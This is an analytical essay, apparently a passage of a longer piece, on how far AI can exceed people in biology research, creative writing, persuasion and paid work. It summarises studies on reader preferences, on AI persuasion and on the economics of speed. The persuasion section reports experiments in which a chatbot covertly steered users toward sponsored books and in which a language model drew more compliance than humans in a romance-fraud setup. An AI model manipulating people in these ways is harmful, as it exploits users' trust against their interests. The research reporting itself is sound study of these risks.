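Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic's first experiments, which people carried out, suggest that it may be programmable like CRISPR, but outside scientists had not reviewed the results when the company announced them. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results do not demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. Anyone could have found the repeats in the database, but learning their function requires laboratory experiments. If the search would have taken an expert two months and finding the function takes two years, an instant search shortens the project from 26 months to 24.

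### How much more intelligence could achieve

Amodei accepts that intelligence alone is not enough. He lists five things that can limit what it achieves:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
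- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose limits, through laws on clinical trials, for example, or by being slow to change their habits.
- Physical laws restrict what anyone can build.

He thinks that the first four restrict progress most in the short run, and that intelligence gradually gets around many of them, for instance by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal experiment. He predicts that millions of copies of an AI far better than today's scientists could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that they could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

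Many biologists object that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more data or improve bad data. Amodei replies that they are thinking of AI as a tool for analysis, while he means a virtual biologist that chooses experiments, directs people or robots to run them and invents new ways of measuring. This is a good answer to the complaint about data quality, but the experiments would still take just as long.

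He argues from history that biology rewards intelligence. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and the same few scientists often make several of them. CRISPR was known in the 1980s, but nobody turned it into a gene editor for another 25 years. Both facts have other explanations too. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets money and talented colleagues, which help with the next. And researchers had to find out by experiment what CRISPR did in bacteria before anyone could use it, so a cleverer person in the 1980s could not have saved all 25 years.

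Under the bottleneck formula, the forecast tenfold speedup in research requires everything other than thinking to fit into a tenth of the present total time. If experiments now take 80% of the time, they must become at least eight times faster. Amodei expects much of this speedup to come from running many projects at once, since most major discoveries don't depend on one another. That seems plausible for work on cells, where a company can build more laboratories. It is harder for trials, because the number of patients with a rare disease is limited, however many copies of an AI are running.

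He also expects a very effective drug to get from start to finish in about a year, and points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. But COVID was spreading fast, so researchers could soon see whether vaccinated people were catching it less often. An anti-ageing drug's effect on lifespan could take decades to appear. Amodei hopes for a reliable biological marker of ageing that changes much sooner. Such a marker would be another test whose predictive validity researchers have to measure. They could do that quickly in short-lived animals, but they would then need to know how well results in those animals predict what happens in people.

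## Writing: readers who disagree about what is good

Readers often disagree about what a short story should do, which makes it harder to say what an AI would have to achieve to write better than people. "Better" can mean that a text is clearer and has fewer errors, that more readers prefer it, or that it has lasting literary worth. By contrast, a trial can show that a drug works because nearly everyone agrees on what the drug should do.

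Superhuman performance is well defined for catching errors and writing clearly, but good professionals are already close to the limit. If a copy editor catches 97 of the 100 mistakes in a manuscript, a perfect program can catch only three more, though it may take seconds instead of days. Instructions can't be clearer than when every reader follows them correctly. Cunningham adds that a sentence has a given meaning only if the average person believes it does, so it is hard to see how an AI could understand ordinary language better than people do. Professional writing also involves choices that clarity doesn't settle. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of legal filings, where reasonable people can disagree about strategy.

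When writing is judged by readers' preferences, "superhuman" has a clear meaning once the readers and the human writers are specified. An AI is superhuman if those readers choose its texts over the best human texts more than half the time.

A text's lasting worth takes the longest to judge. Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* sold poorly after it came out in 1851. Critics didn't widely treat it as a masterpiece until about the 1920s, when they valued different things in a novel than earlier critics had. AI writing is too new to be judged this way, and the people who eventually judge it may use standards that nobody holds today.

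### How disagreement limits a win rate

Suppose judges compare two texts. In 40% of comparisons they choose at random, and in the rest they pick the better text. The better text wins 60% of comparisons on merit and another 20% by luck, so it wins 80%. If judges choose at random in a share *r* of comparisons, then

highest possible win rate = 1 − *r*/2.

These judges prefer the better text 80% of the time, whether it is slightly better or far better. If text A is better than B, and B is better than C, A will win 80% of its comparisons against each. That equals a lead of about 240 points on the Elo scale, and no improvement to A can increase it. In chess, by contrast, a player who leads one opponent by 400 points and another by 800 scores noticeably higher against the weaker one.

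Judges can also disagree because they want different things. If half always prefer spare prose and half ornate, a spare text and an ornate one will each get half the votes, the same split you would expect if every judge tossed a coin. Asking the same judges again would distinguish the two cases, because judges who tossed a coin would often change their answers.

Readers disagree a lot about fiction. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) cites an earlier study in which agreement among three readers averaged 0.40, where 1 is perfect, and was only 0.28 for how surprising a story was. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a small comparison of AI systems for long stories, readers differed by an average of 9 points out of 100 on style and creativity, while the best system led the second by only 6 points. The seven readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*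 (2026) mostly rated their confidence in their own judgement at 4 or 5 out of 5, but they agreed little. However, all seven chose the same story in one pair where the difference in quality was clear.

### One text for everyone, or one for each reader

Suppose a publisher has two equally large groups of readers, who rate three texts out of 10.

| Text | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
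| A | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Compromise | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| A for the first group, B for the second | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If no single text can do better than the compromise, one text can score at most 7.5, but an author who writes separately for each group can reach 9. Disagreement therefore limits what one text can achieve, but an author can exceed that limit by writing for each reader.

The author also has to know which group a reader belongs to. If she guesses correctly with probability *g*, her average rating is 9*g* + 5(1 − *g*), which beats the compromise only when *g* is above 62.5%. A reader's past ratings might easily be enough to guess that well, but a first-time customer may not have any.

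Average ratings can hide this opportunity. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) found that readers mostly agreed about the highest-rated stories, while stories with middling averages were often liked a lot by some readers and not by others. A publisher who looked only at the averages would reject stories that many people would love.

Writing a different book for each reader may be the clearest way for AI to surpass human authors. A human novelist can't do this, but generating 100,000 words of raw text with AI costs about $3 by one 2025 estimate, before any editing. However, many people read a book partly because their friends are reading it, and they can't discuss a book that only one of them has. The best-known blind comparisons give every reader the same texts, so they don't measure how much tailoring would add.

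### Trained writers against a model that has read everything

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the most informative of these comparisons. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, for $75 apiece. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts from the author being imitated. In a second round, the researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the writers had to imitate.

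The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them, though no writer judged her own work. The published odds ratios imply these win rates:

| Share of comparisons won by AI | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, model given instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Quality, model trained on the author | 58% | 70% |
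| Closeness to the author's style, instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Closeness to the author's style, trained on the author | 74% | 80% |

The odds ratios make the difference look larger than the percentages do, because each ratio divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's odds. For example, the MFA readers' 58% becomes an odds ratio of 1.87.

The readers' agreement with each other can be used to estimate the highest win rate a writer could get. After the extra training, the MFA readers' judgements of quality had a kappa of 0.67, and the general readers' had a kappa of 0.12. If all disagreement comes from random choices, as in the simple model above, the MFA readers chose at random about 18% of the time, and the better passage could win at most 91% of comparisons. The AI's 58% is far below that, so in their shared opinion it wrote the better passage in about 60% of pairs. General readers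 would have chosen at random between half and two-thirds of the time, depending on how the researchers calculated chance agreement, so their limit is between about 67% and 76%. The AI's 70% is therefore about the most that any writer could have got from them. This is a rough calculation, because lasting differences in taste would also lower kappa.

Several of the human writers have since won major fellowships or sold books. But they were imitating another author after reading 20 excerpts, while the trained model had processed everything that author had published. The test doesn't compare AI with Atwood writing as herself. The models are also at least two generations out of date, so current models given only instructions may win more often than these did.

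Part of the improvement came from removing clichés and other signs of AI writing. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions, but 3% of those from the specially trained models. Clichés explained about a sixth of the link between a passage looking AI-written and MFA readers preferring the alternative, and this effect nearly disappeared after the extra training.

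The two groups of readers also wanted different things. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons judges gave in what appears to be the same contest. General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow, while the MFA readers wrote about voice, imagery, syntax and characters' inner lives.

### Other contests

In early 2026 the *New York Times* asked readers to choose between short passages by famous writers and versions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after seeing the originals. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took part and chose the AI 54% of the time. In an earlier count, reported in *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, Claude won 65% against the astronomer Carl Sagan but between 44% and 50% against the four novelists and poets, so its overall lead depended on the Sagan pair. With tens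 of thousands of readers, the result for each pair is very precise, but five pairs are far too few to rank Claude against human writers in general.

FlowingData (2026) points out that these short passages don't require a writer to stay coherent for long. Longer work is harder to test because it takes so long to read. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compared first chapters by a specialised model with chapters by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The general models did best on clarity and local consistency, but all the models were poor at holding back background information until the story needed it. Language models helped score the chapters, so the results are weaker evidence than human readers' choices.

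Older studies seemed to contradict each other about the quality of AI writing. In one 2024 study, ordinary readers preferred AI poems to poems by Shakespeare and other major poets. In another, experts found that stories by professionals passed three to ten times as many tests of creativity as AI stories. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for an explanation in five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and changes of mood, and trained a model of each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, cared more about readability and rich vocabulary, and the other, mostly experts, cared more about themes and the emotional course of the story.

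This fits the later MFA study well. But the experts and non-experts in Marco and colleagues' data mostly judged different stories, which may explain some of the difference between the groups.

### When readers know who wrote it

People who buy a book usually know who wrote it, or think they do. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people, changing only what readers believed about who had written a text. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* puts the average drop in ratings at 6.2% when people thought AI was involved, which would lower a story's rating from 7.0 to about 6.6. Describing the AI in more human terms, or as a collaborator, did not reliably reduce the drop.

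Those experiments ended in June 2024, and the effect may not be stable. An early version of the research, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), found no meaningful effect for short stories. *Know Your Author* (2026) also found that an AI label did not reliably change ratings, even though readers assumed the author had spent far less time on the story. That study could have missed a small drop, so it doesn't contradict the 6.2% drop.

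The effect seems to be larger in personal writing. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025) told 261 people how much AI had contributed to various texts. Trust in the writer generally fell, most of all for social and personal messages. A letter of condolence matters partly because a friend took the trouble to write it, and better wording can't replace that. Whether an AI could write a better letter than the friend therefore depends on whether we judge only the words.

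### Why many AI stories are alike

A judge who compares one AI story with one human story can't see that the AI writes similar stories for other readers. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews evidence of this repetition. A comparison of 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human ones found that the model strongly favoured rhyme, four-line verses and a narrow vocabulary. Another study found that plot elements recur when a model writes repeatedly, while different people rarely come up with the same plots. A model could therefore win most comparisons and still produce a collection too repetitive for readers to want to finish. The repetition would also remove much of the advantage of writing for each reader individually.

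More varied stories seem possible. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that when developers turned a model that continues any text into an assistant, its stories became more predictable, but its preference for predictable stories hardly changed when it judged other models' work. A developer might therefore get better stories by generating many and letting the model choose.

That would work only if the model were a good judge. In mathematics, a reliable checker can turn thousands of mostly bad attempts into a success. But in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, the automatic judge's ratings for style and creativity had a correlation of only 0.38 with human ratings. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* says language models cannot reliably tell good writing from bad.

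### Predicting the next word

Predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in existing text is one part of writing that can be scored exactly, and it is the main way language models learn. If a model gives the correct token a probability *q*, its loss is log₂(1/*q*) bits, so lower is better. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for a probability of 1/8. Researchers often report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

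In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in web text. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a tiny model beat every participant. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each did no better than the rest. The gap was considerably smaller for whole words, so some of it may come from people's unfamiliarity with tokens. People also did worse than small models in a separate experiment that estimated perplexity.

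This makes models superhuman on this measure, but they can't reach a loss of zero. Suppose the words "She ordered a cup of" lead to "coffee" half the time and to "tea" and "cocoa" a quarter of the time each. A perfect predictor has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. This is the *entropy* of the next word, and it is a kind of irreducible error. A predictor that considers all three words equally likely has a loss of 1.58 bits. In general,

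expected loss = entropy + cost of using the wrong probabilities.

Text has entropy because writers have choices. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives Claude Shannon's estimate for printed English as about 1 bit per letter, compared with 4.8 bits if all letters and the space were equally likely. Entropy is lower for children's stories and higher for fiction and poetry. Nobody knows the exact minimum, because a model's loss includes its own errors as well as the text's entropy. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that on Wikipedia, the compression program gzip uses 2.58 bits per byte (roughly one letter), while methods based on language models use about 0.85. A better model might use even fewer.

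Getting closer to that minimum doesn't make a model a better writer. A model predicts text better by learning what people usually write next, including their clichés. A woman in a story might order a cup of hot water because she can't afford tea. A perfect predictor would correctly give "hot" a low probability because few authors would choose it, but a good writer has to know when the unlikely word is right for the story.

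*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) measured this difference with 28 models. Each model was given the beginning of a professional short story and wrote the next sentence. Sui then used the model's own predictions to measure how surprising its sentence and the author's were. The author's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising, and the gap was larger for stories from the *New Yorker* than for stories from writing workshops. Training models to follow instructions also widened the gap. Some gap is inevitable because a model's own writing is easy for it to predict, but measures that correct for much of this showed a difference in the same direction.

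More surprising text also tended to get higher quality scores, though the benefit levelled off at the extremes. It has to level off at some point, because random letters are as surprising as text can be but aren't good writing. Measuring surprise can therefore help detect when a model's prose is too predictable, but not which surprises are good.

### Whether taste can be discovered

Some people think that good writing has qualities readers can learn to recognise, even if few value them yet. William Wordsworth wrote in 1815 that every great and original author has to create the taste by which readers will enjoy him. If that is right, an AI might also find new ways of writing that readers later come to admire.

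*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* tries to show that reasons can settle disagreements about whether writing is good. It praises a passage in which Cormac McCarthy compares war to stone, because both endure and both existed before people did. The comparison would fail if the stone were a marshmallow. It criticises Claude's reply to Hilary Mantel, about a man whose letters have several meanings, because its sentences don't support one another. But one commenter thought that passage was really good and found several layers of meaning in it. Reasons can help readers notice more in a passage, sometimes including strengths that the critic missed.

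The other position is that taste is only what particular people like. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* cites the critic Mark McGurl's history of American writing programmes, in which "show, don't tell" gave way in the 1960s to "find your voice". On this view, the MFA readers agreed because they had similar teachers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them after telling them that they had preferred AI passages. Many lost confidence in their judgement, and some began to define good writing by the author's intention and effort instead of the result.

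Schooling probably doesn't explain all the agreement. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested about 1,200 criteria for judging texts. One model labelled texts by a criterion, and another tried to work out the criterion from the labels. The second model could identify simple patterns, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, but the results suggested that even much larger models would struggle with other criteria, such as comic voice. People had moderate to high agreement on 76% of these difficult criteria, so they evidently share some judgements that models can't yet convey in words. But people who agree on whether a story has a comic voice may still disagree on whether that makes it good.

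Even if taste is only a record of preferences, an AI could lead it in a weaker sense, by writing something that readers like but had never thought to ask for. Its popularity could then attract more readers, as popularity attracted listeners to many songs in the Music Lab. To find out whether readers had discovered something or merely followed one another, researchers could give the same unfamiliar books to several groups with different teachers and no contact with each other. If the groups' opinions grew more alike after years of rereading and discussion, that would be good evidence for shared standards that readers can discover. An AI trained only on first impressions would learn little about those standards, because its training would reward the books that readers liked at once.

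## Persuasion: limits set by the audience

Persuasion is easier to score than prose because researchers don't have to agree on what makes an argument good. They can measure what people think or do after a conversation and compare the results with those of similar people who talked about something else. But the listener decides whether persuasion succeeds, so much of what limits it is outside the persuader's control.

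Suppose a campaign writes to 1,000 people who oppose a new tax. Only 200 of them reply, and the right arguments could win over 80 of those. A human campaigner wins over 40. In general,

people persuaded = people contacted × share who engage × share who are persuadable × share of these whom the persuader wins over.

A perfect persuader would win over all 80, twice as many as the human but still only 8% of the people contacted. The human could do as well by getting 400 people to reply. Of the 120 who reply but won't change their minds, some have held their view for decades, some would lose money under the tax, and some distrust anyone who writes to them. Some of the 80 may also change back after hearing from the other side. A longer conversation or a more trusted messenger could make more people persuadable, but probably not everyone.

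In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The prediction covers only such cases, a condition they call critical. They discount tests in which people lose little or nothing by agreeing. In some tests, people only have to say that they believe a claim. In another, they could give up a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

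### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and several groups of people in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, usually for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these listeners and others who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

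| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
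| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, earned a bonus that depended on how persuasive they were, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written instead. After coaching, they improved by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The lead in the last row uses only AI conversations from the coaching experiment, while the other rows pool three experiments. In the first experiment alone, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points.

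No individual did better than the AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the best person's effect at 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments. Their method pulls uncertain individual results towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

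Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Speed evidently matters in typed debate, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to matter in few tasks outside games. However, the platform blocked copying and pasting, and people couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Debaters who could paste prepared paragraphs might close some of the gap, and would be closer to the humans in Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, who have simple automated tools.

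In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children tried to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a real £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised it by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is still far too large to be due to chance. However, the canvassers may be better at speaking to people than at typing to them.

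Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the listeners again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants got another £1 to keep or give away. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

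### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. It measured how much more persuasive various changes made the AI.

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
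| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Methods that train for persuasion, small and large open models | 2.3 |
| The same methods, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Asking for facts and evidence, not just persuasiveness | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The small gain from personal information is surprising, since many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. Facts mattered more than personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report that Hause Lin and colleagues also found that AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

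Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when the researchers asked it to argue with information, compared with 78% otherwise. But falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people, since telling one model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. A model that makes many claims quickly may just get more of them wrong. In the 2026 contests by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether listeners thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

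Bigger models are more persuasive, but only by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, so gaining five more points would take about 1,400 times as much. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, perhaps because companies train them in such different ways. They estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would have an effect of 15.9 points. Newer models had an effect of about 13 points in the 2026 contests. The experiments differed in their topics and comparison groups, so the lower figure doesn't prove that progress has stopped, but there is no sign of a sudden leap.

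The audience's attention may soon become the limit. In the 2026 contests, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The restricted one made about 12, and its effect was 4.2 points smaller. If the number of claims explains the whole difference and every doubling has the same effect, a doubling adds about 2.6 points. Another 2.6 points would then require about 74 claims, or one every 11 seconds for 14 minutes. Few people could follow that, and the listeners in these experiments were paid for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily sit through such demanding conversations.

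### Agreeing and acting

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Using information about the issue to argue for it was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised the share who signed by 16 percentage points.

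Hackenburg and colleagues tested only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they can't rule out a moderate link between changing opinions and changing behaviour. They also found that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who already did. This finding bears more directly on self-interest, because getting supporters to sign, though useful to a campaign, only helps them do something they already favour.

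### Whether the prediction has failed

These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction on its own terms. A £1 donation is a smaller sacrifice than the £20 donation they had already discounted as evidence, and someone who cares about children may be glad to have made it. Changing one's opinion of a policy requires no sacrifice.

The results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction, which was that trained humans are already close to the limit. In typed conversations about policy, the AI's effect was about one and a half times that of elite debaters, so the debaters must have been well below the limit. People may be near the limit only when the listener has something to lose, because such listeners almost never give in to anyone, but that would need separate evidence.

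Three other studies come closer to testing self-interest. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61% of people chose one, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search page. Few noticed the steering. However, chatbot users were about as likely as search users to keep their book when offered $1 instead, so it isn't clear that the chatbot harmed them. Once they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, which suggests that a few regretted their choice. The study did not compare the chatbot with human salespeople.

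Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested an AI on 10,101 people who made decisions about policy, investments and food supplements. They compared it with written information cards, not with human persuaders. The AI significantly affected what people did with their bonus only in the investment task, where they could stake about a dollar and would then double it, keep it or lose half. If those three results were equally likely, staking the dollar would bring an average gain of 17 cents, so accepting such a bet on an AI's advice is not clearly against a person's interest.

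The closest test is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), which studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals build an emotional relationship with a victim before proposing a fake investment. Participants trusted a language model more than they trusted human operators, and 46% complied with the model's request, compared with 18% for the humans. This is some evidence against the prediction, especially if the operators were skilled. But complying with a new friend's request in an experiment is very different from handing over one's savings.

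### What would settle it

A fair test requires a measure of self-interest that doesn't depend on what the person chose. Otherwise, any voluntary choice could count as self-interested, and no result could refute the prediction. Researchers could offer people either £10 or £5 and have the persuader argue for the £5, with no charity or other benefit involved. They should compare the AI with a team of experienced salespeople or negotiators who have prepared material. If the AI persuaded 15% of people and the team 5%, and most of those persuaded regretted their choice once they knew the purpose of the test, the prediction would have failed for small sums.

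Repeating the test with larger sums would show whether the AI keeps its lead. Researchers could return the money afterwards, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that experiments are not allowed to cause people real harm, so nobody can test ruinous decisions this way. Banks' fraud records could show how much victims lose to AI and to human scammers, but they would be weaker evidence because criminals may use AI on different people from those whom human scammers target.

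### Many small effects or one decisive conversation

A persuader can have a large influence by talking to many people, without being very persuasive in any one conversation. Suppose a million people vote, and a campaign's AI talks to 50,000 of them for 14 minutes each. If 1% of those 50,000 switch from one candidate to the other, 500 votes move and the margin changes by 1,000, enough to decide only a very close election. Human campaigners would need nearly 12,000 hours to hold the same conversations, which would cost about £350,000 at the debaters' hourly rate. An AI can hold them all at once, so it could have more influence than human campaigners even if it were no better at persuading.

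The campaign would still have to find 50,000 voters willing to talk for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches usually varies much more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more. They also tested one persuader at a time, but in an election the other side replies. If both campaigns use equally good AI, their effects may largely cancel out.

Talking to many people helps most when persuading any of them is enough. A fraudster who succeeds with one person in 10,000 can expect 100 victims from a million conversations. Someone who needs a particular bank official to approve a transfer can't move on to the next person, and an average effect of 13 points on a policy question is very weak evidence of whether that official will give in. The bank can also require two officials to approve each transfer independently. If an AI has a 5% chance of persuading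 each official, this rule lowers its chance of success to 0.25%.

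## Paid work: what an advantage over experts is worth

An AI that is no more persuasive than a human campaigner can still win more votes by talking to more people. In much paid work, too, an AI can be superhuman in speed and cost without doing better work than an expert. Suppose an analyst writes one market report a day and charges $500 for it. An AI writes reports of the same quality for $5 each, and a company runs 1,000 copies that each finish 20 a day. Together they produce 20,000 reports a day, more than any consulting firm could.

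The value of this advantage depends on demand. A client who needs only one report saves $495 and gains nothing from the other 19,999 reports.

Copies of an AI don't get tired, but they are also more alike than people are, so they may all make the same mistake. If each of a hundred accountants has a 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule, about one will get it wrong. If an AI misreads the rule, every return it prepares under that rule may be wrong. But the mistake is easier to fix once somebody notices it, since a single correction can reach every copy.

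### Whether speed matters

Examples suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor are only partly right in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay when they call people's lack of speed irrelevant in most areas.

Suppose a company has ten working days to check 40,000 contracts before it buys a competitor. A lawyer can read 40 a day, so reading them all would take 100 lawyers, and most buyers would read only a sample. An AI that reads no better than a lawyer can read every contract, and may find an expensive clause that the sample missed. Speed matters here because it determines how thorough the check is, even though no single contract needs a quick response. Speed also matters when a company discovers a security flaw, because it has to repair the flaw before attackers use it, so an ordinary repair today may be worth more than an excellent one next week.

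In other work, speed adds little. An architect who designs a hospital in an hour instead of six months shortens a five-year project by only a tenth, because the builders still need the other four and a half years. A teacher who prepares lessons instantly doesn't get a child to read much sooner.

Fast reactions are rarely important, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but how much work someone can finish by a deadline often is. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* similarly replies that AI working only at a human level could have an important impact through its speed and scale. For example, such AI could watch every training experiment closely and stop the failing ones early, freeing computers for better ideas. The essay is less sure about the value of millions of Nobel-level thinkers, since existing scientists may be enough to find most of the ideas that are ready to be found.

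The time available can also decide who does better. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. A short deadline will still favour whoever starts fastest, although those agents are now old and current ones can work usefully for much longer.

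### Three ways that quality pays

How much a customer gains from better work depends on the task.

In a *threshold task*, work only has to be good enough, and skill beyond that adds nothing. Suppose an accountant charges $300 for a tax return and makes a mistake on 3% of returns, and each mistake costs the client $1,000 on average. A perfect accountant who charged the same would save the client an average of $30 per return. An AI that makes just as many mistakes as the first accountant but charges $5 would save $295.

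Small improvements in reliability can be worth much more when many steps all have to succeed. If a machine has 100 essential parts and each works 99% of the time, the machine works only 37% of the time. If each part works 99.9% of the time, the machine works 90% of the time. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the cheap seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

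In a *proportional task*, each improvement brings a similar benefit, and the total depends on the size of the operation, so even a small headroom can be worth a lot of money to a large company. Suppose the best possible delivery routes would cost 4% less than those that human planners choose. An AI that achieves half of this saving is worth $20 million a year to a company that spends $1 billion a year on deliveries, but only $2,000 to a bakery that spends $100,000.

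In a *contest*, the reward depends on doing better than a rival. Suppose two companies sell chips at the same price and split a $10 billion market equally. If one uses AI to make its chip 3% faster and its share rises to 70%, its sales rise from $5 billion to $7 billion. In a lawsuit over $100 million, raising one side's chance of winning from 50% to 55% is worth $5 million to that side.

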